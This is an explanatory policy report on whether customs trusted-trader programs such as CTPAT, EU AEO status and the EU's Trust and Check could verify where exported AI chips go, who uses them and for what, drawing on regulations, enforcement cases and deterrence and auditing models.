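# Can trusted-trader customs programs verify the end use of advanced AI chips?

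## How trusted-trader programs and chip export controls work

Trusted-trader programs are customs schemes that certify firms as low-risk, then inspect their cargo less or clear it faster than other firms' cargo. Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. The two developed separately. Customs officers built trusted-trader programs to keep weapons and contraband out of shipping containers, while security agencies use export controls to keep sensitive technology away from hostile armed forces. Governments have a reason to consider combining them for advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Chip sellers and their customers want faster approval, and governments want proof that chips are not diverted to a place, user or use that the permission does not cover. Certifying trusted firms might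 meet both needs if the certificate gave officials real information about where chips go and how they are used.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licenses, and its processing has slowed. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and processed nearly 20 percent fewer applications, according to official figures in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). In its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS calls this pace expeditious, noting that the law allows 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown delayed reviews late in the year.

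Chip firms report much longer waits than the BIS average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered, 56 percent reported an average wait above 180 days, and more than half reported losing business as a result. The survey rests on 31 substantive responses, gathered through trade associations with a stake in the subject, and CSIS acknowledges that firms with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The two findings are still compatible, because the BIS average covers everything it licenses, including firearms, while about two-thirds of the CSIS respondents came from the semiconductor industry and 77 percent counted China as a primary market.

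Not all of that wait is vetting, though. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to sit at the last stage until BIS's leaders settled on a policy, and certification would not shorten that delay. The case for certification is stronger for exports to friendly countries. Chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to an industry count reported in the Transport Topics article *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

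*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. BIS has few people to stop this smuggling. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, 247 of them in enforcement, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An agency of that size cannot visit every data center that holds American chips. Customs authorities also had too few people to check everything two decades ago, and they responded by deciding which firms to trust.

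### The trusted-trader bargain

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that the next weapon might arrive as cargo. Opening every container would "bring global trade to a halt", in the words of the World Customs Organization's *Framework of Standards to Secure and Facilitate Global Trade* (2005). So in November 2001 the US customs service, now US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), offered importers a deal called the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). Seven importers joined initially.

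GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes how a company joins CBP's trusted-trader program. The company applies voluntarily and sends CBP documents showing that it meets minimum security criteria, which cover areas such as container seals, staff screening and the choice of business partners. CBP's specialists vet the application. If they approve it, the company becomes "certified" and can receive conditional benefits. The specialists then validate the company by checking its security practices and those of the firms in its supply chain. A company that passes becomes "validated", and one that does more than the minimum becomes "exceeding".

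The main benefit is that a higher status can lower the risk score CBP's computers give every arriving shipment, which generally makes an inspection less likely. Members can also use faster lanes at land borders and seaports. CBP can suspend or expel a member if drugs or other contraband turn up in its cargo.

Congress wrote CTPAT into law in 2006. By August 2025 the program had almost 11,000 participants, and CBP credits them with over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. CBP runs the program with 157 people and $40.5 million a year, which makes the model appealing to people who know how few staff BIS has. CTPAT certifies firms, so CBP can review each firm carefully but only occasionally, and spend the rest of its inspectors' time on cargo from companies it knows less about.

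Members of the World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body of national customs authorities, adopted what they now call the SAFE Framework in June 2005, drawing on CTPAT and similar schemes in Sweden, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the framework, a certified firm is called an authorized economic operator (AEO), meaning any party to the international movement of goods, from manufacturer to port, that a customs authority has approved as meeting the organization's security standards or equivalent ones. A full AEO program followed in 2007, according to the organization's *WCO SAFE Package*. Under mutual recognition, two customs authorities agree to honor each other's certifications, so a firm vetted in one country gets lighter treatment in the other.

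Under the 2005 text, certified firms undertake to guard their shipments against tampering "until they are released from Customs control at destination". This is meant to stop someone from hiding a bomb or fentanyl among legitimate goods in transit. With chips, the concern is the goods themselves, and problems may begin only after customs releases them.

### What a chip license does

Advanced chips are used in communications products and medical devices as well as AI systems and weapons, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it did so because China uses such chips to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve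 the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS later extended the controls to other countries to counter Chinese efforts to obtain chips by transshipment or use them in data centers abroad.

A license is the government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The exporter applies, naming the parties, the quantity and the intended use. BIS screens the application against its watch lists and can refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. According to GAO, each makes its own recommendation, and disagreements go up through an interagency process until they are resolved. BIS may attach conditions to an approval. It may also visit the recipient before or after shipment, which it calls an end-use check. BIS also maintains the Entity List of foreign parties to which exports need a special license, and it investigates suspected violations.

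Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025 took place before shipment. The checks covered 73 countries and every kind of controlled goods. An approved license also doesn't mean that the goods have shipped. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) that House records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped".

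Those approvals reflect a policy change that President Trump announced in December 2025. BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS has since pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

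Under the new policy, applicants must show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer has its own export compliance procedures, including customer screening, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. In July 2026 BIS went further with the United Arab Emirates and approved the government and certain companies there to receive advanced chips and servers without a license. In both cases the decision depends partly or wholly on BIS's assessment of the recipient as an organization, much as CBP's treatment of a container depends on its assessment of the importer.

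### From the designer to the data center

Suppose that Nvidia, in California, designs a chip that will end up in a data center in Malaysia. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chip. A server builder, perhaps Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, buys it, installs it in a server with other chips, and sells the server to a distributor. Few companies distribute servers on a large scale, and the main ones are Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The distributor sells the server to a reseller, one of many smaller firms around the world, and the reseller sells it to the data center. The chip has then been sold four times, and Nvidia was a party only to the first sale. Some customers instead buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder.

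The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that most AI chips sold abroad are designed by American companies and made in foreign factories, which makes diversion much harder for American law enforcement to detect. If the server builder's plant is also in Asia, the Malaysian chip never crosses a US border, so CBP officers never see it. CTPAT, which rewards members with easier treatment of US-bound cargo, doesn't cover it either. Customs authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia do handle the chip and may have certified some of the firms in the chain. But even if every firm held AEO status, their commitments under the 2005 framework would end when customs released the server, and the reseller could pass it on a month later.

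Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, US export rules cover some goods made abroad with US technology, even if those goods never pass through US customs. In June 2026, the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-produced sensors and automotive software to Huawei without a license.

Liability is less consistent along the chip supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, though they must inquire when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. The reseller is also liable, wherever it is located, but US officials may have no practical way to inspect its books without help from the government of the country where it operates.

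### Where, who and what for

Checking whether the parties have kept to the terms of a license requires establishing three separate facts: the end location (where the chip is), the end user (who owns it or has access to it), and the end use (what it computes). Avellar and Grunewald sort their verification methods this way, which is useful because a chip can comply with the license on one of these and violate it on another.

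The server in Malaysia could stand in the building named on its license, with matching serial numbers and a BIS-approved owner that has no ties to China, and still serve a Chinese military laboratory. The owner could be renting out its machines over the internet to a front company for the laboratory. An inspector could confirm the location and the owner, write a truthful report, and miss what the controls exist to prevent. The tenant also counts as an end user because it has access to the chips, so ownership records identify only some of the end users. Even knowing the tenant's real name would not establish the end use, because an engineering firm with a respectable business in crash simulation can run a weapons calculation on the same rented machine.

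In its 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. It also told them to scrutinize data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which could supply enough computing power to train AI models for Chinese clients. In May 2026, BIS clarified that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license to receive advanced chips even if the company itself is located elsewhere. A November 2026 rule covers remote access.

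Any method of checking on chips, including customs certification, should therefore be judged by which of these facts it establishes, when it does so, and whether it would still work on a firm that lies. Timing matters because the facts can change. A seller looks into a buyer's ownership before the sale, but the buyer can take on a new tenant the week after delivery. Delay-based location verification estimates a chip's position from how long it takes to answer signals from servers at known places. It works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot reveal that a crate of chips has disappeared from a warehouse.

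Firms that lie are a harder test for trusted-trader programs. AEO standards begin with a self-assessment against the criteria, and a smuggler can fill in the form as well as an honest firm can. Smugglers also prepare for inspections. In a March 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with Super Micro conspired to send servers to China illegally. To hide the missing servers, the scheme allegedly used non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check their guides' credentials and make sure that the equipment runs.

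## What customs certification checks, according to its own rules

A government can learn from a customs certificate only what the firm had to prove to get it. The programs' rules therefore show the most that certification could verify if officials carried out every check well. GAO found that CBP has not always done so. Most of the rules concern the certified firm's own past conduct, books, buildings and staff. They cover its direct customers only lightly and its customers' customers hardly at all. In the Malaysian example, the data center was the chip's fourth buyer.

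### The international standard

The SAFE Framework is a template countries use to write their own AEO laws. The World Customs Organization published the current edition for its 186 members on 15 September 2025, according to Freight News' *WCO publishes its new SAFE Framework of Standards*.

The conditions for AEO status cover a firm's record of obeying customs rules, its bookkeeping and solvency, its cooperation with customs, its staff training and crisis planning, and the security of its cargo, vehicles, premises, staff and trading partners. The condition on trading partners matters most for chips, but it is mild. Before signing a contract, a certified firm should review commercial information about the other company and encourage it to tighten its security. The standard therefore covers only the direct buyer, and only as a possible risk to cargo security. A firm can meet it without learning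 who will own the goods a month later.

Chip distribution ends with many small resellers. Small firms' participation in AEO programs remains low, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes*. Opening the programs to small firms is one of the four main changes in the standard's 2025 edition, according to Aduana News' *La OMA publica el Marco Normativo SAFE 2025*. Until many more join, certification will be least common among the resellers that Nvidia and BIS know least about.

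### What the EU asks of an AEO

The EU replaced its customs code in 2026 with a new one dated 16 September, according to the official record, EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026). The new code has entered into force, and the EU is introducing the changes gradually, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). The new code keeps AEO status, and the criteria for it appear in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text on which the new law is based.

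An applicant must have no record of serious business crime and no serious or repeated breaches of customs, tax or related rules. It must be solvent and keep commercial records, and transport records where appropriate, that allow customs officers to check its goods. The law offers two authorizations, and a firm may hold both. For the one that gives access to simpler customs procedures, the firm must also show practical competence or professional qualifications. For the one that brings lighter security treatment, it must also have suitable measures covering logistics, staff, access to its premises and "the identification of its business partners".

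One criterion comes close to export control. The applicant must show "satisfactory procedures in place for the handling of licences" under other laws that customs officers apply. According to the law's preamble, these include public-security measures, trade policy measures and sanctions. An exporter that habitually shipped controlled goods without a license should therefore fail. But officials check whether the firm has a working routine for obtaining and filing licenses, not whether the end user named on a license exists or does what it promised. The clean-record criterion is also limited, because breaches of these other laws count only if the customs authority knows about them. A reseller that had broken only American export rules would probably have a clean record under the EU's definition.

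A customs authority has up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete and normally 120 more to rule on it, with a possible 30-day extension, so an applicant might wait 210 days. That is far longer than the 76 days that U.S. licenses to export chips to allies take, by an industry count. But a firm goes through vetting only once, and the status has no expiry date.

Because the status doesn't expire, firms and customs officers have to monitor for changes after certification. A certified firm must watch its own compliance and report anything that could affect its status. Customs officers must do an in-depth check at least every three years, including a site visit and a review of internal records. Legislators added this duty after the EU's Court of Auditors criticized uneven national practice. If a firm has been established in the EU for less than three years, officers must also monitor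 it closely in the first year after certification.

The law provides three ways to take the status away:

- Officials suspend it when they suspect there are grounds for withdrawal but do not yet have the evidence, or when they want to give the firm time to put a failing right.
- They revoke it when the firm no longer meets the conditions or breaks its obligations. In exceptional cases they can delay the effect by up to a year.
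- They annul it when the firm knew, or should have known, that its application was wrong, and correct information would have changed the decision. Annulment normally runs back to the day the status began.

Officials can annul a firm's trusted-trader status if the firm lied, but they have to discover the lie first. Revoking or suspending the status does not normally affect goods that the firm has already placed under a customs procedure.

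Suppose the reseller in the Malaysian example were a Dutch company with AEO status. An officer on a three-yearly visit could find the invoice, the transport documents, the export license and the name of the Malaysian buyer. These records are useful because a diverter would have to forge a consistent set and keep it for years. But they don't cover what happens after the buyer receives the server, so they would look the same if the buyer moved it to Shenzhen in the second week.

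Certification is more useful for checking end use if the certified firm is the data center operator. An operator inside the EU that imports its own servers could apply, and officers would then visit the site where the chips are supposed to be. They could ask to see the racks, but no criterion requires them to count the racks or match serial numbers, and none covers the operator's own tenants.

### Trust and Check

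The EU reform adds a higher status called Trust and Check, open to importers, exporters and some customs agents who have traded regularly for at least two years. They must meet AEO-style criteria and a new requirement to run an electronic system that gives customs officers data on the movement of their goods "as close to real time as technically possible". Where relevant, officers also get access to the trader's accounts, commercial and transport records, licenses, and tracking systems that show, where appropriate, the location of goods. Officers examine three years of the applicant's data before granting the status.

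Officers must visit at least every two years instead of every three. Traders must also tell them about any change in ownership, corporate structure or trading model, while ordinary AEOs must report such changes only if they could affect their status. If a national authority is slow to act on a suspect trader, the Commission can order suspension or revocation. Of the customs schemes discussed here, this one comes closest to what a chip regulator would want, because it gives officers continuous access to traders' files instead of an occasional look at them.

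In return, traders can carry out certain controls themselves and release goods on the authorities' behalf. According to EU4Armenia, an EU information site, the most reliable companies can release goods with no active customs intervention. The law makes an exception where other legislation requires approval before release, which presumably covers export licenses.

For chips, the status has three gaps. First, only the trader opens its systems to customs, not its customers, so tracking would normally stop at delivery. Second, fraud triggers automatic suspension, but the only other automatic trigger concerns the importer's duty to ensure that *incoming* goods comply with the law. An exporter that broke license conditions without committing fraud would fall under the general rules on suspension and revocation. Third, few firms may join. The law firm King & Spalding's *Europe Council and Parliament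 agree on EU customs reform*, written before the law passed, predicts that the scheme will favor a relatively small group of well-resourced traders. The scheme might suit the largest distributors but is less likely to suit resellers.

The data system will also take years to build, and national authorities will keep recording their certification decisions in existing systems until 28 February 2034. They remain responsible for operational controls, according to the consultancy EY, while a new EU Customs Authority in Lille strengthens risk analysis across the EU.

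### What CTPAT checks

CBP sorts CTPAT's minimum security criteria into twelve groups, and GAO gives an example of each:

- **Management:** a contact person who knows the program and briefs senior managers, a written risk assessment, and staff training in how to report incidents.
- **Cargo:** written procedures for inspecting vehicles and containers, for controlling high-security seals and for keeping out pests, and an internal investigation as soon as the company learns of an incident.
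- **Sites, staff and systems:** physical barriers around cargo, rules for issuing and withdrawing badges, employee screening, and regular tests of network security.
- **Business partners:** a written, risk-based process for screening new partners and monitoring current ones, including checks for money laundering and terrorist funding.

The first three of these headings, which cover eleven of the twelve groups, apply equally to shipments of furniture and AI servers. Only the business-partner criterion deals with the other party to a sale, and it belongs to a program designed to stop terrorism and contraband. A front company that buys servers for a Chinese laboratory with legitimate money and has no link to terrorism could pass both checks GAO mentions.

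A company reaches the validated level only after officers visit its facility to confirm that its paperwork is accurate, according to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026). It is less clear how thorough or uniform the visits are. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in the program's 23rd year that an advisory group to CBP was still working on standardizing them. The group also planned to propose a common approach to trusted partners across government agencies, which could one day connect CTPAT to BIS.

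CTPAT also mainly serves US imports, while the chips at issue are exports. Exporters can join, but most of the benefits apply to US-bound cargo, so an American company that ships servers abroad benefits mainly when foreign customs services honor its certificate. Foreign manufacturers can join only if they are in Canada or Mexico, which excludes the chip factories of Taiwan and the server plants of Southeast Asia. A separate part of the program, CTPAT Trade Compliance, lets members take responsibility for monitoring their own compliance with trade law, but it is for importers.

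### Ownership enters the rules

Until recently, customs certification had little to do with who owns a company, but that is changing for imports into the United States. A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) calls for importers to disclose their owners, beneficial owners and business affiliations. Under a CBP rule that takes effect on 5 January 2027, foreign importers must be CTPAT-validated or use a customs broker that is. According to Newsroom America, the rule defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over an entity or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. This definition is meant for shell companies that hide who runs them. Before accepting a client as American, brokers must examine documents such as corporate charters and financial statements, which they must keep for five years.

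Chip diverters also use shell companies, and BIS's rules depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent is located. A check like this on foreign buyers of chips would be directly relevant to verifying the end user. But it would miss a Chinese investor with a 20 percent stake and no provable control, and it would miss a data center's tenants. CBP is also applying the check to companies that send goods to the United States, where chip diversion is not the concern.

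CBP is also considering requiring importers to produce the documents that foreign exporters file with their own customs services, including export declarations, licenses and permits, according to Morgan Lewis' *CBP Seeks Broad Expansion of Importer Supply Chain Disclosure Requirements* (2026). For AI chips, such a requirement would be more useful in the countries that import them from the United States. If Malaysian customs asked importers of advanced servers for the American export license, or for the reason none was needed, an official outside the supply chain would compare the named recipient with the actual one when the servers arrived.

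The United States and the EU are both turning trusted status from a reward into a condition of trade. Under the EU reform, platforms and sellers outside the EU that sell goods directly to its consumers will need an EU-based representative with AEO or trusted-trader status, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026). A government could in principle do the same for chips by letting only certified firms handle them.

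### What one customs authority learns from another

Under the new EU code's terms for mutual recognition, foreign firms certified at home can get the benefits of the EU's security authorization if the EU accepts their country's criteria as equivalent. That country must normally do the same for EU firms, and an international agreement or an EU trade law must back the arrangement.

Under the 2012 decision in which the United States and the EU recognized each other's programs, the two sides exchange limited information about each member: its name, address, membership status, date of validation or authorization, identification number, and any suspension or revocation. They may agree to share more, but the list does not include the validation report. A French officer can therefore learn from this information that CBP validated an exporter in Texas, and when, but not what CBP's specialists saw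 there or who the exporter's customers are.

Recognition goes further inside the EU. When a certified firm asks for a simplified procedure, customs authorities are not allowed to re-examine criteria that another member state has already examined. This saves work but makes the status only as reliable as the least careful authority that grants it. For chips, the most useful item on the transatlantic list is probably the notice of suspension or revocation, since it could warn every partner country about a reseller that one of them had caught.

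### Where customs status meets export control

Export control agencies also certify trusted firms. An agency can grant a bulk license, which covers many shipments over a period, to an exporter with an internal compliance program. This program is a written system for classifying goods, screening customers, obtaining licenses and keeping records. Validated End-User authorization certifies the recipient rather than the exporter.

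The EU connects the two systems loosely. In its 2019 guidance on compliance programs for dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), the European Commission told firms that AEO status can help with a program's record-keeping and physical security. It left customer screening to the firm's export control staff. The guidance recommends checking the stated end use, all the parties to a sale and the risk of diversion, which would include a distributor's onward sales. The guidance is not binding, but the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires exporters that use a "global" authorization (a license covering several end users or countries) to have a compliance program unless the licensing authority considers one unnecessary.

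Customs certification and export control are closer together in Singapore because one agency, Singapore Customs, runs both. Its Secure Trade Partnership, an AEO program, certifies supply-chain security. Its Strategic Trade Scheme covers permits for controlled goods, and firms with sound compliance programs can get permits for repeated shipments. The agency assesses companies for its schemes under a common framework, but the two approvals are separate, so a firm with excellent warehouse security still has to show that it screens its customers.

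In Japan and South Korea, the trade ministries handle these licenses. Japan's special general bulk license is for exporters that have registered a compliance program with the ministry and undergone an inspection. South Korea grades exporters' compliance programs, and exporters with high grades can get more comprehensive licenses.

All four systems require more checking of the buyer's own customers than customs certification does. Exporters generally have to find out who the end user is and what it intends to do with the goods, even when they sell through a distributor. A firm that learns of a planned weapons use cannot just ship under its bulk license. But the government inspects the exporter's procedure for asking about end use, and the answer usually comes from the customer, so an exporter with an excellent program can pass on a false end-user statement in good faith. BIS's 2026 policy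 on H200 sales to China goes one step further down the chain by requiring the Chinese buyer to have its own procedures for screening customers, though the evidence for those procedures also initially comes from the buyer.

The table below assumes that officials carry out each requirement fully. "Before" and "after" refer to delivery to the data center.

| Requirement | End location | End user | End use |
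|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, solvency, competence (AEO) | None | Before: background on the seller only. After: none | None |
| Records and license procedures (AEO) | Before: declared destination. After: delivery papers, if the firm keeps them | Before: name of the buyer. After: none | Before: use stated on the license. After: none |
| Security of cargo, sites and staff (AEO, CTPAT) | Before: protection against theft in transit. After: none | None | None |
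| Business-partner checks (AEO, CTPAT) | None | Before: identity of the direct buyer. After: renewed checks on current partners (CTPAT) | None |
| Site visits (AEO, CTPAT) | After: possible only if the data center is itself certified | After: the operator, but not its tenants | None |
| Data access (Trust and Check) | Before: near-real-time tracking. After: none in most cases | Before: buyer named in the trader's records. After: none | Before: license on file. After: none |
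| Ownership disclosure (US rules for importers) | None | Before: major owners, but only for goods entering the United States | None |
| Mutual recognition | None | Before: confirmation that a firm holds a status | None |
| Compliance program (bulk licenses) | Before: stated destination. After: whatever the exporter follows up | Before: stated end user. After: whatever the exporter follows up | Before: stated use. After: whatever the exporter follows up |

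## What models of vetting and inspection predict

The rules set what officials may ask a firm, but whether asking reduces diversion also depends on which firms apply, how much a diverter earns and how often an inspector visits afterwards. Economists and operations researchers have modeled these questions for shipping containers, air passengers and polluting factories. None of their models covers chips, and the analogy fails in places, but much of the reasoning still applies.

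### Who gets in

Vetting lets some diverters through and turns some honest firms away. Suppose that 10,000 firms apply for certification and 1 percent of them, 100 firms, are diverters. Suppose also that officials reject 80 percent of the diverters and 5 percent of the honest firms. They then certify 20 diverters and 9,405 honest firms, so diverters make up about 0.2 percent of the certified group. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. In general, if d is the diverters' share of applicants, r the share of diverters that officials reject and h the share of honest firms that they reject, the diverters' share of certified firms is

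d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − h)].

The result is sensitive to d, and certification can raise d because diverters gain more from fewer checks than honest firms do. If the benefit draws in diverters until they are 10 percent of applicants, the same vetting certifies 200 of them alongside 8,550 honest firms, and their share of certified firms rises to about 2.3 percent. To bring that share back to 0.2 percent, officials would have to reject about 98 percent of diverters instead of 80 percent. Counting firms may also understate the problem, since one certified diverter could handle thousands of chips.

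### What a certified firm stands to lose

In the standard theory of deterrence, as Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes it, a firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it. For a diverter, the cost of obeying is the profit it gives up. Write G for that gain, q for the chance of detection, P for the penalty and V for the value of the certified status the firm would lose. Diversion does not pay if

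q × (P + V) > G.

If a diversion gains $50 million and the authorities detect such diversions 10 percent of the time, the penalty and the value of the lost trusted-trader status must together exceed $500 million to deter it. If the authorities also recover the gain from those they catch, the threshold falls to $450 million. At the same detection rate, a penalty the size of the one Bosch agreed to pay, about $36 million, would by itself deter only diversions that gain less than about $3.6 million.

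Certification gives a firm a status worth V that it could lose, but it lowers q, the chance of detection, if the firm's reward is fewer inspections. If certification halves q, the firm's expected loss from cheating rises only if the status is worth more than the whole penalty. That could be true of a large distributor that would lose years of fast shipments. It is unlikely to be true of a shell company that exists for one deal, which can abandon its status and may have no assets to pay a fine.

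A government could avoid this trade-off by giving certified firms faster licenses and inspecting them as often as before. Chip sellers complain mainly about waiting, so they might accept this arrangement. But it would not save inspectors any time, and saving their time is half the appeal of a trusted-trader program.

It would also have to avoid leniency toward members. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) modeled cases in which deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable. They found that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or run compliance programs can increase the harm, because this makes misconduct more profitable. If officials treat a certificate as a reason for a smaller fine, P falls along with q.

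### How many chips to count

The detection rate q is the product of two chances: that inspectors visit a site, and that they notice the missing chips once they are there. Sampling theory deals with the second. If a share f of the chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Those 59 checks work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 5,000. Inspectors can be fooled, though, and the Super Micro indictment alleges an attempt to fool them with replica servers. If half the missing chips pass as present, inspectors need 119 checks for the same 95 percent chance, and if all of them pass, no number of checks is enough. These numbers are also illustrative.

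They also assume that chips go missing one at a time, whereas diverters are more likely to move whole servers. If each server holds eight chips and 5 percent of the servers are gone, inspectors who check all 64 chips in eight servers have in effect made only eight independent checks, and their chance of finding a gap is about 34 percent. Detection is also less likely if a diverter takes fewer chips. With 0.5 percent of chips missing, 59 independent checks find a gap only about 26 percent of the time.

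Even if inspectors count chips perfectly, q, the yearly chance that they detect missing chips, cannot exceed the share of sites they visit each year. If they visit one site in ten and notice missing chips in 95 percent of cases, q is 9.5 percent, about the rate in the deterrence example. Inspectors also cannot tell from a count who rents the chips.

### How often to audit members

*Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) models CTPAT as a game. CBP first decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect containers, and how often to audit members. Trading firms then decide whether to join, given what the program's security measures would cost them. Finally, terrorists pick the container that offers them the best prospects.

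A firm that has joined can skip the security work and still enjoy lighter inspection. Bakshi and Gans conclude that without audits, or something like them, CBP cannot stop members from doing this. The most tempted member is the one whose security costs just equal the benefit of membership, B. If that firm shirks and an audit catches it, it loses B and pays a penalty of k times B. With a yearly audit rate of a, shirking stops paying when a × (1 + k) × B is at least B, so CBP needs

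a = 1 / (1 + k).

If the penalty equals the benefit, k is 1 and CBP must audit half its members each year. At the time, CBP planned to recheck each member every three years, which by this formula would be enough only if the penalty were at least twice the benefit. Bakshi and Gans acknowledge that they count only one benefit, fewer inspections, and that counting others might lower the required audit rate.

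Their model makes auditing look easier than it is, because they assume an audit always reveals shirking. If audits missed shirking half the time, CBP would have to audit every member every year at k = 1. They also assume that members pay for audits by private auditors and that CBP can supervise those auditors at a fixed cost, but experiments have tested how honestly such auditors report.

For a given inspection capacity, the program with these audits lowers CBP's expected losses from an attack and does not raise trading firms' costs, compared with having no program. But Bakshi and Gans assumed that joining makes a firm's containers safer, so their result cannot be evidence that it does.

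Bakshi and Gans also found that CBP may gain by inspecting some containers more than security requires, because the delay persuades firms to join. In the cases they solved, adding inspection capacity reduced membership. By the same logic, if BIS processed ordinary licenses faster, fewer chip firms would seek certification. Firms must also notice the benefit. In a survey of CTPAT members that they cite, 35 percent of importers reported fewer inspections after joining, while 44 percent reported no change and so had little to lose by expulsion.

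The model fits chips worst in its assumption about who the violator is. In the model, member firms are tempted to save money on guards and seals, and the attacker is an outsider. With chips, the certified firm may itself be the diverter, and its gain can far exceed the value of membership. If membership is worth $5 million and the penalty is also $5 million, a firm that is certain to be caught loses only $10 million, a fifth of the gain in the earlier illustration.

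### Sorting firms by their record

Regulators often inspect rarely and fine lightly, yet most firms comply. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In his model, a regulator divides firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines more heavily. When the regulator catches a violation by a firm in the lenient group, it moves that firm to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning.

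Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe the predicted behavior. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. Firms in between cheat while they are in the lenient group and comply in the strict group until the regulator moves them back.

Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students. In one setup, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars, and a violator in the strict group faced a 50 percent chance of a 300-dollar fine. The expected fine was 150, so cheating was cheaper in the short run. But compliance was worthwhile over time because a student found complying in an inspection had a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, where inspections were rarer and the fine was 50. Students complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group, where the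 model predicts 100 percent, and 11 percent of the time in the lenient group, where it predicts zero.

A trusted-trader program resembles the lenient group in Harrington's model, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use one for chips. Friesen shows that sorting firms by compliance record saves inspections only if the regulator will accept partial compliance. If it wants every firm to comply all the time, the expected penalty in the lenient group must exceed the cost of compliance, so the regulator has to inspect that group as often as it would without sorting. Friesen also devised a scheme that needs fewer inspections, in which firms move into the strict group at random and leave only after passing an inspection, but it works only for modest compliance goals.

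The case for sorting firms depends on how much diversion a government can tolerate. Losing a few chips matters little, but one diverted shipment large enough for a big AI cluster could matter a great deal. A government might therefore limit lenient treatment to small shipments and inspect all large ones.

The best evidence that sorting works comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency marks repeat or serious offenders as high-priority violators and gives them more inspections and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) fitted a model to more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants and simulated enforcement that ignored a plant's record. With fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164 percent. But the agency also inspected compliant plants regularly during those years, and a refinery cannot easily escape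 a bad record by moving or changing its name, as a chip reseller can by closing and registering again.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs, which is surely the situation with chip resellers. *Regulatory dealing* instead attributes the same pattern of low fines and high compliance to an agency tolerating some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.

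### When violators know who gets a light check

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) studied the system that selected US airline passengers for extra searches and argued that selecting people by profile can be less secure than searching them at random. A group that can find out which of its members the system rates as low-risk can give those members the important jobs. Trusted-trader certification makes finding out easier, because officials tell each firm its status.

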